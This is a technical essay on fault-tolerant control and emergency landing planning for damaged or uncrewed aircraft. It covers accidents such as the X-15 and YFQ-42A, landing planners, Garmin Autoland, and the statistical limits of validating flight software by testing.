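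NASA also simulated damage by using the aircraft's canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, to make it less stable in pitch. The network helped more in those tests. According to a project summary by Bosworth, the real aircraft was more stable than its model predicted, so the simulated damage was milder than the team had intended.

### The X-15 accident

The best-known accident involving adaptive control happened on 15 November 1967, to one of NASA's three X-15 rocket planes. The X-15 flew from thick air, where its control surfaces were powerful, to the edge of space, where they had almost no effect, so no fixed gain could suit both. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the adaptive system kept raising its gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held it there.

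The system worked well on most of its 65 flights. The aircraft responded to the pilot in almost the same way at nearly all speeds and altitudes where the air was thick enough for its control surfaces to work. Pilots usually didn't notice when electronic components failed, partly because the changing gain compensated for the failures. But the gain could also rise too far, and then slack in the mechanism and saturation in the electronics could turn the small oscillation into a growing one.

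On the aircraft's last flight, an experiment's electric motor began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. The pilot, Michael Adams, drifted off heading while using an attitude display whose readings meant different things in its two modes. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

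*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that the aircraft came out of a spin after three turns and entered an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees per second, the fastest they could move. Seventeen seconds after that, the aircraft started to break up, and Adams died.

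The adaptive system probably removed the last chance of recovery, although it did not start this accident. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from the oscillation. They think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the system when he took manual control, and that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the accident the only fatal flight accident on a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control.

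In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) tested whether a modern adaptive law would have done better than the original controller. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. With a model of the original controller, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off heading and then went into a spinning dive, but with the modern law it recovered and completed the flight.

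A major difference is how the modern law handles saturation. When an actuator reaches its limit, part of the tracking error comes from the limit rather than from wrong parameters. The modern law calculates that part, e_Δ, and learns only from the remainder:

e_u = e − e_Δ

Without this step, a controller can keep increasing its parameters to correct an error that no command could remove.

Dydek and colleagues' simulation shows that a modern control law can handle a fault that a model of the old one cannot. Their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with their controller is too strong. They chose the 80% loss because it reproduces much of the accident, but investigators describe a combination of electrical, display and human failures. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or the pilot's recovery from it.

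Engineers have since used concepts from the X-15's adaptive control system in the one for the Space Launch System rocket, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

### Flying with part of a wing missing

When an aircraft loses part of one wing, that wing produces less lift, so the aircraft rolls towards it. Any aileron on the missing part is also lost. A team at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an flew an aircraft with this kind of damage and described the results in *Fault-Tolerant Control for Fixed-Wing Aircraft with Asymmetric Damage* (2025).

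The controller combines several of the methods above. A fast trimming step finds new control positions that balance the damaged aircraft. An attitude controller then calculates the moments needed to follow commands, and an adaptive allocator learns how to produce them with the remaining surfaces. Trimming comes first because the imbalance acts continuously. If the allocator had to learn the new balance from the tracking error alone, the aircraft would roll in the meantime.

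The flight experiment included autonomous take-off and landing, so it is more relevant to autonomous aircraft than the F-15 tests, where a pilot was always part of the control loop. However, the team used wind-tunnel measurements of the damaged aircraft to guide the controller's design. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the method can handle known damage than that it can handle unmeasured damage.

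### Correcting the measured acceleration

Incremental inversion avoids much of the need for a model by measuring the aircraft's acceleration and correcting whatever is missing. Over a few hundredths of a second, the aircraft's speed and attitude hardly change, so nearly all of any change in acceleration comes from the actuators:

x′ ≈ x′₀ + BΔu

Here x′₀ is the acceleration just measured and Δu is the change in the commands. If ν is the desired acceleration, the controller solves for

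Δu = B⁻¹(ν − x′₀)

When there are more actuators than accelerations to control, an allocator replaces B⁻¹. The constant push from a jammed actuator is already included in x′₀, so the controller can correct for it without estimating it.

In the aileron example, the jam reduces the moment from 1 to 0.26. If the controller divides the missing 0.74 among all three surfaces by the usual rule, the left aileron's share has no effect, but the other two raise the moment to 0.67. The next two corrections raise it to 0.85 and then 0.93. The controller recovers most of the moment in three steps without diagnosing the fault, provided the surfaces can move quickly enough to complete each step.

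The method's weak point is measuring angular acceleration. Gyroscopes measure rotation rate, so the software has to calculate acceleration from small differences between readings, which amplifies noise. Filtering the noise adds delay, so the measured acceleration no longer matches the current position of the actuators. The controller still needs B to be roughly right. If damage reversed the effect of a control surface, each correction would increase the error.

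Voß (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Control in Over-Actuated Hybrid Tilt-Rotor Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, tested incremental inversion on a winged drone whose four rotors each tilt about two axes. The software chooses commands by minimising a cost with three parts:

cost = error in acceleration + distance from preferred settings + size of the change in commands

A four-rotor drone repeatedly recovered from a simulated motor failure in hover and could still follow a position command afterwards. It did this without spinning, by leaning to a new attitude and tilting its three remaining rotors.

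Measured accelerations were not enough for this recovery. The second part of the cost function includes a preference for level flight, so the original controller would have resisted the lean that the drone needed. An outside signal identified the failed motor, and the software then changed the actuator limits and the weights in the cost function. The failed motor never stopped completely, because the software could not command a speed below 150 radians per second, which is 15% of the motor's maximum speed and produces about 2% of its maximum thrust.

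### Planning several seconds ahead

The methods so far choose commands for the present moment. Predictive control simulates the next few seconds many times with different commands, and chooses the sequence that minimises

Σ (‖x_k − r_k‖² + ρ‖u_k‖²)

where r_k is the desired state at step k, and ρ is the penalty on control effort. The sequence has to obey the model x_{k+1} = Ax_k + BΛu_k + d and stay within the actuators' limits. The aircraft carries out the first command, measures its new state and repeats the calculation. After a fault, the software replaces Λ, d and the limits, much as Zhou and Wang's quadrotor sets a failed rotor's thrust limit to zero.

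Looking ahead helps most when an actuator is weak. Suppose an aircraft is rolling at 12 degrees per second towards a bank limit of 30°, and full aileron slows the roll by 12 degrees per second squared. Stopping takes one second, during which the aircraft rolls another 6°, so the controller has to apply full aileron by 24°. If the ailerons have lost half their effectiveness, stopping takes two seconds and 12°, so the controller has to start at 18°. If it still uses the model of the undamaged aircraft, it starts at 24° and the aircraft reaches 36°, even with full aileron.

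Underestimating the ailerons' effectiveness is less dangerous in this case than overestimating it. If healthy ailerons are modeled as weak, the aircraft only begins to stop the maneuver sooner than necessary. A designer who is unsure of the diagnosis can therefore plan with the lower end of the estimated effectiveness.

A predictive controller has to finish its calculation within each control cycle. This is hard on small flight computers, especially with so many rotors and servos to command, so Yang and colleagues chose simpler methods for their hexacopter.

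### Training on simulated faults

Reinforcement learning moves most of the computation to before the flight. Software flies a simulated aircraft many thousands of times, with different faults and gusts, and adjusts a control policy to increase its average reward:

maximise the average, over faults and flights, of Σ r(x_k, u_k)

The reward r is higher when the aircraft stays close to its intended path and lower when it uses extreme commands or crashes. Once trained, the policy can compute a command quickly, even on a small computer.

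A policy can receive the diagnosis as an input, as in the 2026 hypernetwork controller that describes jams with six numbers. One neural network converts the description of the fault into settings for a second network, which flies the aircraft. This lets the controller behave very differently after different jams, but a wrong stuck angle would produce settings for the wrong jam. A policy can instead infer the fault from recent commands and measurements, which avoids a separate diagnosis but makes the inference harder for engineers to check.

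A policy's average success rate in training can hide a serious weakness. If 1% of the training flights contain a particular fault and the policy crashes on all of them, its overall success rate falls by only one percentage point. Designers can include rare faults more often, but only those they have thought of. There is usually no proof that a trained policy's error will stay within a limit after a new fault, as there is for the adaptive law above.

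Simulations also provide much of the evidence for this approach. For example, the reinforcement-learning controller for landing a regional jet was tested with a weakened elevator only in simulation. The flights with missing rotors and wing damage used controllers that engineers had designed from equations.

### When the diagnosis is late or wrong

A stability proof applies only to the system it describes. The F-15's original network had a Lyapunov proof that its errors and weights would stay bounded, yet its pilots experienced oscillations. This does not contradict the proof, because an oscillation can be bounded and still be too large for the pilot or the aircraft's structure.

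Many proofs for active controllers also start once the controller has the right diagnosis. By then, the aircraft may have deviated too far to recover. Take the unstable system x′ = x + λu, with u limited to between −1 and +1. If a fault reduces the control effectiveness λ from 1 to 0.5, the largest possible correction is 0.5, so no controller can bring the system back once x exceeds 0.5. With no correction, a deviation of 0.1 reaches that point in 1.6 seconds. A proof that ignored the limit on u would guarantee recovery even from starting points where it is impossible.

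A robust law can protect the aircraft while the diagnosis is incomplete, but a wrong diagnosis can take the aircraft outside the range of losses the law can handle. Suppose the three roll surfaces in the allocation example are controlled by a law that stays stable when they lose up to half their combined effectiveness, the range that Cai and Lovera check. With the left aileron jammed and no diagnosis, each extra unit of demand still produces 0.56 units of moment, a 44% loss that the law can tolerate. If the software then switches off the right aileron by mistake, each extra unit of demand produces only 0.2 units of moment, an 80% loss that the proof does not cover.

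Software should require stronger evidence to switch off an actuator than to make a small adjustment. Before acting, it could also check the diagnosis by moving each aileron slightly.

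## Replanning the flight and landing

Even after a control law steadies a damaged aircraft, the aircraft may be unable to fly its original flight plan. The route may require turns or climbs beyond its reduced limits, or end at a runway too short for its new landing speed. In *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues at NASA describe regaining control as only the first part of the problem. Fault-tolerant guidance then converts the diagnosis into limits on the flight path and searches for a route and landing site that satisfy them.

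### Turning with less thrust

A multirotor turns by leaning, so that part of its thrust points sideways. If T is the total thrust and φ is the angle of lean, staying level requires

T cos φ = mg

and the sideways acceleration is T sin φ / m. Eliminating φ gives the greatest acceleration the drone can manage without losing height:

a = √(T² − (mg)²) / m

Suppose a quadrotor can normally produce thrust equal to 2.4 times its weight. If one rotor fails and the quadrotor can no longer rely on the opposite one, its usable thrust falls to 1.2 times its weight. At speed v, its tightest level turn has a radius of v²/a, where a is its maximum horizontal acceleration.

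| Usable thrust | Greatest lean | Sideways acceleration | Turn radius at 10 m/s | Stopping distance from 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × weight | 65° | 2.2 g | 4.7 m | 2.3 m |
| 1.2 × weight | 34° | 0.66 g | 15 m | 7.7 m |
| 1.2 × weight, with a tenth held back for gusts | 22° | 0.41 g | 25 m | 12.5 m |

Halving the thrust more than triples the turn radius, because holding the drone up takes as much thrust as before, which leaves far less for turning. A path between obstacles 10 metres apart may now lead the drone into one of them. Slowing down is often the easiest remedy. At 5.7 metres per second, the weakened drone can again turn within a 5-metre radius if it uses all its thrust. The real limits are somewhat worse than those in the table because a drone takes time to tilt, especially if it is spinning.

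The planner in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, which guided a drone through a forest after a rotor failure, treats reduced thrust as its main safety limit. It first searches for a collision-free path, then adjusts the path's shape and timing to stay within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It cautiously counts the rotor opposite the failed one as lost too. It doesn't model the battery, but it favours short flight times because shorter flights usually use less energy.

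### Gliding without an engine

For an aeroplane that has lost its engine, the main limit is how far it can glide. In a steady glide at an angle γ below the horizontal, lift balances W cos γ and drag balances W sin γ, where W is the weight. The slope of the glide is therefore drag divided by lift, and in still air

range = height × lift / drag

An aircraft 1,500 metres up with a lift-to-drag ratio of 9 can glide 13.5 km in still air. If it flies at 35 metres per second into a 10 metre-per-second headwind, it covers 25 metres of ground for every 35 metres of air, and the range falls to 9.6 km. Damage that adds 30% to the drag reduces the range to 7.4 km.

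Turns cost height as well. If the aircraft keeps the same lift-to-drag ratio, a half-turn at bank angle φ loses

πV² / (g × (lift/drag) × sin φ cos φ)

where V is the speed in a straight glide. This aircraft loses 87 metres at a bank of 45° and 136 metres at 20°. A fault that limits its bank angle to 20° therefore costs it more than 400 metres of range each time it has to turn back.

A weakened engine makes the calculation much less certain. If its remaining thrust cancels a fraction p of the drag, the range becomes

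height × (lift/drag) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.7, the aircraft could travel 45 km in still air. But if the diagnosis puts p between 0.6 and 0.8, the range could be from 34 to 68 km. If the engine then stops, the aircraft can only glide. A cautious planner would use the extra thrust to improve its options while staying within gliding distance of somewhere to land.

Software can check the estimate by comparing the height the aircraft loses with the distance it flies through the air, but it also has to estimate the wind. In a demonstration in *Altitude-Loss Optimal Glides in Engine Failure Emergencies* (2023), an aircraft loses its engine at 2,500 metres and heads for the second-best landing site because the wind direction prevents it from reaching a better one with a paved runway. Popular flying apps already draw a ring on the map showing how far an aircraft can glide, and AOPA's *Unusual Attitude*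 suggests connecting this kind of ring to the autopilot of small aircraft. A ring based on the undamaged aircraft's glide ratio would be too large after damage that adds drag.

Near the ground, an aircraft needs speed as well as height so that it can slow its descent before touchdown. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026) considers an aircraft that loses propulsion at or below 36 metres and can control only its angle of attack. It calculates the combinations of speed, height and descent angle from which the aircraft can touch down with a vertical speed of no more than 0.91 metres per second. The method lets the aircraft briefly exceed its normal operating limits if that helps it land safely.

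### Choosing a landing site

Emergency planners usually start by discarding sites the aircraft can't reach. In *Multi-level Adaptation for Automatic Landing with Engine Failure under Turbulent Weather* (2022), the software calculates a path to each of four sites. The aircraft would crash before reaching one of them, so the software picks the one with the shortest flight time of the other three, about ten minutes.

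NASA's planner ranks sites by expected loss of life, including people on the ground. For a leg of D nautical miles, it estimates the chance of keeping control as

(P × 0.9^S × 0.99)^D

where P is the chance that the damaged aircraft stays under control for one mile in calm air, and S is the severity of any bad weather, from 1 to 5. The 0.99 allows for the damage getting worse. For the runway, the planner uses a rule of thumb:

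length needed in feet ≈ 40 × (approach speed − headwind), with both speeds in knots

If the runway is shorter than that, the planner multiplies the chance of success by the available length divided by the length needed.

Suppose damage forces an aircraft to land at 180 knots. With a 20-knot headwind, it needs 6,400 feet of runway. One airport is 20 miles away but has 5,000 feet, and another is 50 miles away and has 10,000 feet. The weather is good and P is 1.

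| Chance per mile that the damage gets no worse | Success at the near airport | Success at the far airport |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 64% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 71% | 78% |

A difference of half a percentage point in one number changes which option is best, and nobody can measure that number during the flight. Meuleau and colleagues intended such figures only as a rough way to rank the options, and expected diagnostic software to supply this number eventually.

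Most of the expected deaths from a risky approach can be people on the ground. The planner's model counts a crash as killing everyone on board and everyone within a tenth of a square mile. With 100 people on board and 5,000 per square mile below, a 1% chance of losing control on the approach means six expected deaths, compared with one over empty land. At a 20% chance, the figures are 120 and 20. The case for a detour around a city therefore gets stronger as the damage gets worse.

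In 2010, NASA tested the planner in a full-motion airliner simulator with five crews of professional pilots, as Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues report in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*. The simulated damage affected the fin, the horizontal tail or the left wing. In a few difficult cases, crews took more than 20 minutes to choose a landing site when using a simple list of airports, and four or five minutes when using the planner. The planner made no measurable difference in mild weather, when a large airport nearby was usually the obvious choice.

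The planner highly ranked a 7,000-foot runway with a strong headwind, but several crews instead chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which had blowing snow and a strong crosswind. Nearly all of those crews crashed, while the crews that chose the shorter runway generally landed successfully. These results support the planner's ranking, although the samples were small and the crews grew familiar with the scenarios.

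A more recent planner also accounts for other air traffic. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, simulate a Cessna 182 without engine power around Washington, D.C. Their software scores each runway and gives the most weight to how much spare height the aircraft would have on the way there. Wind and runway size count for less, and military and commercial airports get lower scores. The software then searches for a path that avoids busy air routes and, in some tests, populated areas.

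The study limited planning to three seconds, roughly the time a Cessna takes to settle after an engine failure. Within that limit, the search had a 62% chance of finding a path with less exposure to air traffic than a simpler path made of arcs and straight lines. When the search also considered risk to people on the ground, its chance of reducing the combined risk was 36%. The simpler path serves as a fallback, so a slow search rarely leaves the aircraft without a plan. The study assumes that the wind is steady and known, and that at least one landing site is within reach.

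Air taxis and delivery drones may fly where there are no runways. *On a geometric graph-covering problem related to optimal safety-landing-site location* (2025) describes how to choose the cheapest set of emergency landing sites that keeps every point on a route within a safe distance of one. That distance depends on the fault, so a network designed for one failure may leave parts of the route too far from a site after a worse one. A drone can also use its camera to look for a clear spot. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) reports safer results in four urban settings than landing at random, which is a weak baseline.

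### Planning with an uncertain diagnosis

NASA's planner requires the damaged aircraft's flight envelope as an input, and Meuleau and colleagues call its availability the biggest assumption in their work. Engineers can store envelopes on board for predictable faults such as a failed engine, but not for every way a wing might break.

The most cautious approach uses only speeds and bank angles that the aircraft has already flown safely since the fault, but this may rule out the best landing site. For example, an aircraft that has been flying at 180 knots might be able to use a runway 800 feet shorter if it could land at 160. The software could test the lower speed by slowing the aircraft at a safe height and monitoring the control effort, as in the earlier rudder example. If the control surfaces have enough travel left at 160 knots, the aircraft can take the shorter runway. If not, it speeds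 up again and continues to the longer one.

Meuleau and colleagues built a prototype that makes conditional plans of this kind. It models the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for choosing actions when the true state is uncertain. Each test manoeuvre is valuable because it may reveal a better option, but risky because it may put the aircraft into a state it can't recover from.

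The envelope can also change during the flight. If fuel leaks from a damaged left wing, the aircraft may at first roll left because that wing has lost lift, then right as the wing becomes lighter. The safer crosswind direction for landing therefore depends on when the aircraft arrives.

*Situational Awareness and Decision-Making for Distressed Aircraft* (Lopez and Sarigul-Klijn, 2009) uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which can leave some of the evidence uncommitted. For example, 0.5 of the evidence might support airport A and 0.2 airport B, with 0.3 undecided. The support for A then lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and the support for B between 0.2 and 0.5. The wider these ranges are, the more the choice could change with better information. The paper's rules also make turns wider as the estimated damage increases, and send a severely damaged aircraft to the nearest airport.

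Replanning also has to account for masking. Meuleau and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots flying damaged aircraft with an adaptive controller slowed too much on the final approach, did not notice that a control surface was nearing its limit, and lost control. In the later experiment, NASA added coloured bands to the display to show safe speeds and bank angles, limits that an automatic planner also needs.

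### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland, an automatic emergency landing system already in service, is designed for when a pilot can't fly, rather than for mechanical failures. It takes over, chooses an airport, lands and stops on the runway. It considers runway size, distance, fuel, terrain and weather, according to Franklin's (2021) EASA article, *Emergency Autoland*.

Garmin confirmed to King Air Magazine that Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025 (*Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*). A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* gives the fullest account. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000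 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically.

Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely. On the way, it broadcast a report of "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. The operator said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, and said the pilots were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned.

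The announcement was a fixed script. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists the system's five messages, and the one that gives the destination and arrival time always includes the words "pilot incapacitation". Loss of cabin pressure can trigger the system because it can make pilots pass out, but a cabin pressure sensor can't detect whether they have. The notice tells controllers to assume a medical emergency on board.

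The pilots' own radio calls didn't make clear whether they were incapacitated. Another pilot told AIN that he heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure and then go quiet. According to Ryan in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the FAA said that it was investigating and that Autoland had activated after the aircraft lost communication with air traffic control. The mistaken message seems to have done no harm here, since the aircraft needed a clear runway whether or not its pilots were conscious.

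The flight is good evidence that the system can choose an airport and land a working aircraft, but little evidence about damaged ones, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that the pressure failure affected the engines, control surfaces or autopilot. Franklin warns that Autoland may not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems or runs out of fuel, or if its controls can't move freely. It also needs working Garmin avionics and autopilot. It is therefore not designed to handle a jammed elevator or a failed autopilot servo.

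Autoland can't detect or avoid other aircraft either, and it won't abandon a landing if the runway is blocked, according to the Civil Aviation Authority. More than 1,700 aircraft had the system when King Air Magazine reported on it, and *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro* (Daleo, 2026) reports that regulators have since approved it for another turboprop.

### The X-47B's diversion

The US Navy's experimental X-47B jet did respond to a fault in its own equipment. On 10 July 2013, it made the first two landings by an unmanned jet on an aircraft carrier at sea. On its third approach, one of its three navigation computers failed.

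One of the X-47B's three computers failed during its third landing attempt. The computers constantly checked one another, and the other two detected the failure, Rear Admiral Mat Winter explained in sUAS News' *X-47B aborted third landing attempt* (2013). The aircraft was about four miles behind the ship with its landing gear and hook down, according to The Aviationist (2013). It broke off the approach without human intervention, then waited for instructions from its operator, who sent it to a runway at Wallops Island, Virginia.

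The aircraft detected and isolated the fault and took the first safe action, while people replanned the flight. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* calls the fault a minor error, and a manager at Northrop Grumman, which built the aircraft, expected a reset to fix it. But a carrier landing requires great accuracy close to people and other aircraft, as programme manager Captain Jaime Engdahl pointed out in *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013). With only two computers left, there might have been no way to tell which was right if they disagreed. A runway ashore allowed larger errors, and the Navy had little to gain from another carrier landing that day.

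The King Air's automation could choose a landing site but had no information about the aircraft's mechanical condition. On the X-47B, the automation could identify the failed computer, but operators chose where to land. An autonomous aircraft with a jammed control surface would have to diagnose the fault and use that diagnosis to choose a landing site.

### Parachutes, water and remote pilots

If no runway is within reach, the aircraft needs a fallback that depends less on the diagnosis, and a parachute depends on it least. Cirrus, for example, fits some of its aircraft with both Autoland and a whole-airframe parachute, according to Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system*. The software can deploy a parachute without identifying the failed part. It only has to determine that the aircraft can't land safely by other means and is still high enough and slow enough for the parachute to open. On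 a multirotor, it also has to stop the rotors so that they don't cut the lines.

Once an aircraft opens its parachute, it has almost no control over where it lands. A drone that descends from 120 metres at 6 metres per second in an 8 metre-per-second wind drifts 160 metres. Opening the parachute too early can turn a manageable fault into a landing on a road, but waiting for a better diagnosis may use up the height the parachute needs to open.

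Ditching, or landing on water, requires more information, including the aircraft's glide range, the lowest speed at which it stays controllable, and whether it can raise its nose before touchdown. The Minnesota drone could not raise its nose safely with one elevon stuck. Meuleau and colleagues would add waterways, fields and highways to their planner as last resorts, for when airports are out of reach or too risky.

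The equivalent for an aircraft that can hover is to descend on the spot. *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (2023) includes this as a "land now" action for air taxis, alongside changing heading and continuing the flight. Descending on the spot works only if the remaining rotors can support nearly all of the aircraft's weight and keep it level.

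A remote pilot can make judgements that the designers didn't foresee, but needs a working radio link and enough time. Tekaslan and Atkins suggest that their planner could offer people on the ground two landing paths to choose from. To choose well, they would need to know what has failed, how certain the diagnosis is, and which speeds and bank angles are still safe. A remote pilot who doesn't know those limits could slow the aircraft too much, as the pilots in NASA's simulator did. The aircraft also has to stay stable and avoid obstacles while it waits for an answer, and follow a safe plan of its own if none comes.

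## Why normal flights say little about failures, and how failures are tested

Ordinary flights hardly use the software that diagnoses a fault, changes the control law and picks a landing site. An aircraft can therefore build up a long safety record without testing most of that software.

Suppose a particular fault occurs at random, once in 100,000 hours on average. The chance that T hours of flying contain none is

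P(no fault) = e^(−T/100,000)

If a fault occurs at a constant average rate of once per 100,000 flight hours, the chance that an aircraft flies 10,000 hours, more than a year of continuous flying, without the fault occurring is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

Only encounters with the fault are evidence about how well the software handles it. If the software mishandles a fraction p of them, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)^n. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1% means flying until

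0.99^n = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 300. At one encounter per 100,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year each would need 30 years. If the software mishandles one fault along the way, the requirement rises to about 470 encounters.

| Share of faults mishandled, at most | Clean encounters needed | Ordinary flying | Injected faults, ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
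| 10% | 29 | 2.9 million hours | 5 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 30 million hours | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 billion hours | 5,000 hours |

The last row is the relevant one for airliners. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours and leads to a crash one time in 10,000 causes one crash per billion hours, which is the FAA's threshold. The last column shows why engineers create faults on purpose.

Even these totals are calculated as if every encounter were equally informative, but a jam in cruise is much easier to survive than one just after take-off. If take-off and the initial climb make up 2% of flying time, collecting 300 encounters in that phase would take 1.5 billion flying hours.

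### Joby's flight across the United States

In September 2026, a converted Cessna Caravan flew 3,199 miles in stages from Concord, California, to North Carolina's Outer Banks. It taxied, took off, navigated and landed without control inputs from the safety pilot on board, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026). It also rerouted around thunderstorms and used one of the country's busiest general aviation airports.

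People on the ground supervised the flight from up to 2,323 miles away. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) explains that a remote pilot is legally in command, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control. When the tour began, the aircraft had made more than 400 flights and logged 800 automated hours.

The journey is good evidence that the system can handle normal operations at unfamiliar airports and in changing weather. But in 800 hours, the aircraft had only a 0.8% chance of meeting the once-in-100,000-hours fault at least once. The overall accident rate could also still be high. After T hours without an accident, the hourly rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence, so 800 hours without an accident would be compatible with one every 270 hours. A list of the faults the aircraft had met, and whether the software or a person dealt with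 each, would be better evidence about failures than the mileage.

### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after take-off and was a total loss, though nobody was hurt. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review found that the crash happened because the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

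*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) attributes the mishap to an autopilot fault, not a broken part, and reports that the autopilot uses nonlinear inversion. Like the dynamic inversion on NASA's F-15, this method calculates commands from a model of the aircraft that includes its weight and balance. If an aircraft's wings carry 30,000 newtons and the software places the centre of gravity 10 centimetres from its true position, the model leaves out a pitching moment of 3,000 newton-metres. An undamaged aircraft can then respond to its autopilot much as a damaged one would.

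Controlling an aircraft in normal flight is easier than diagnosing a fault only if the model of the aircraft is correct. About eight months of flight testing did not expose this model error in time.

The new autopilot flew little in those months. After flights had resumed, General Atomics' president, David Alexander, put the total at "like 43 flights". Even 43 flights without a crash would be compatible with a crash rate of one flight in 15. The company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, but on aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard, so that experience was weak evidence about a fighter autopilot.

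Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that the autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot" software that decides on manoeuvres. The crash is therefore evidence only about the autopilot.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing can never establish the failure rates that regulators want from flight software. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

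They then consider two ways to shorten the wait. The first is to extrapolate from the errors engineers find and fix. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A curve through those points reaches the target after 23 fixes. But the later errors occur so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

A second approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But it is hard to show that the failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and errors coincided much more often than they would have if they were independent.

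Even if testing found no coincident errors, that wouldn't show that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would most likely include no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. The common-cause calculation for redundant hardware has the same weakness, because its result depends on the fraction of failures that are shared, which is too small to measure.

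Butler and Finelli see two options, neither of which they like. Regulators could accept much higher failure rates, or engineers could stop trying to establish the rates by experiment.

### Replies to the argument

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion using Bayes' rule. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure,

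P(another s hours without failure) = t / (t + s)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of flying another thousand without one is therefore 50%. Strong evidence from other sources could raise that chance, but such evidence is hard to find. Even if a development method had succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of calculation would put its chance of succeeding on the next at only 11 in 12.

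They still defend the billion-hour target as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this argument. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe practitioners who think numerical requirements for software encourage self-deception, and others who use the impossibility of testing to defend certification based on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions and want engineers to state how confident they are in each claim. They also say they never set a universal limit on what testing can establish. Fast computers now make very long simulated tests possible, but the simulation or its pass-or-fail checks may be wrong.

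Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

Fault handling may be a partial exception to Butler and Finelli's argument. They calculate that testing is practical for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A system that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test needs only 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. But a landing-site planner or a reconfiguration routine acts only after a fault, and simulating 30,000 faults at one minute each takes 500 hours of computing. The fault detector, however, runs continuously on healthy aircraft and could raise a false alarm at any sample, so their argument applies to it in full.

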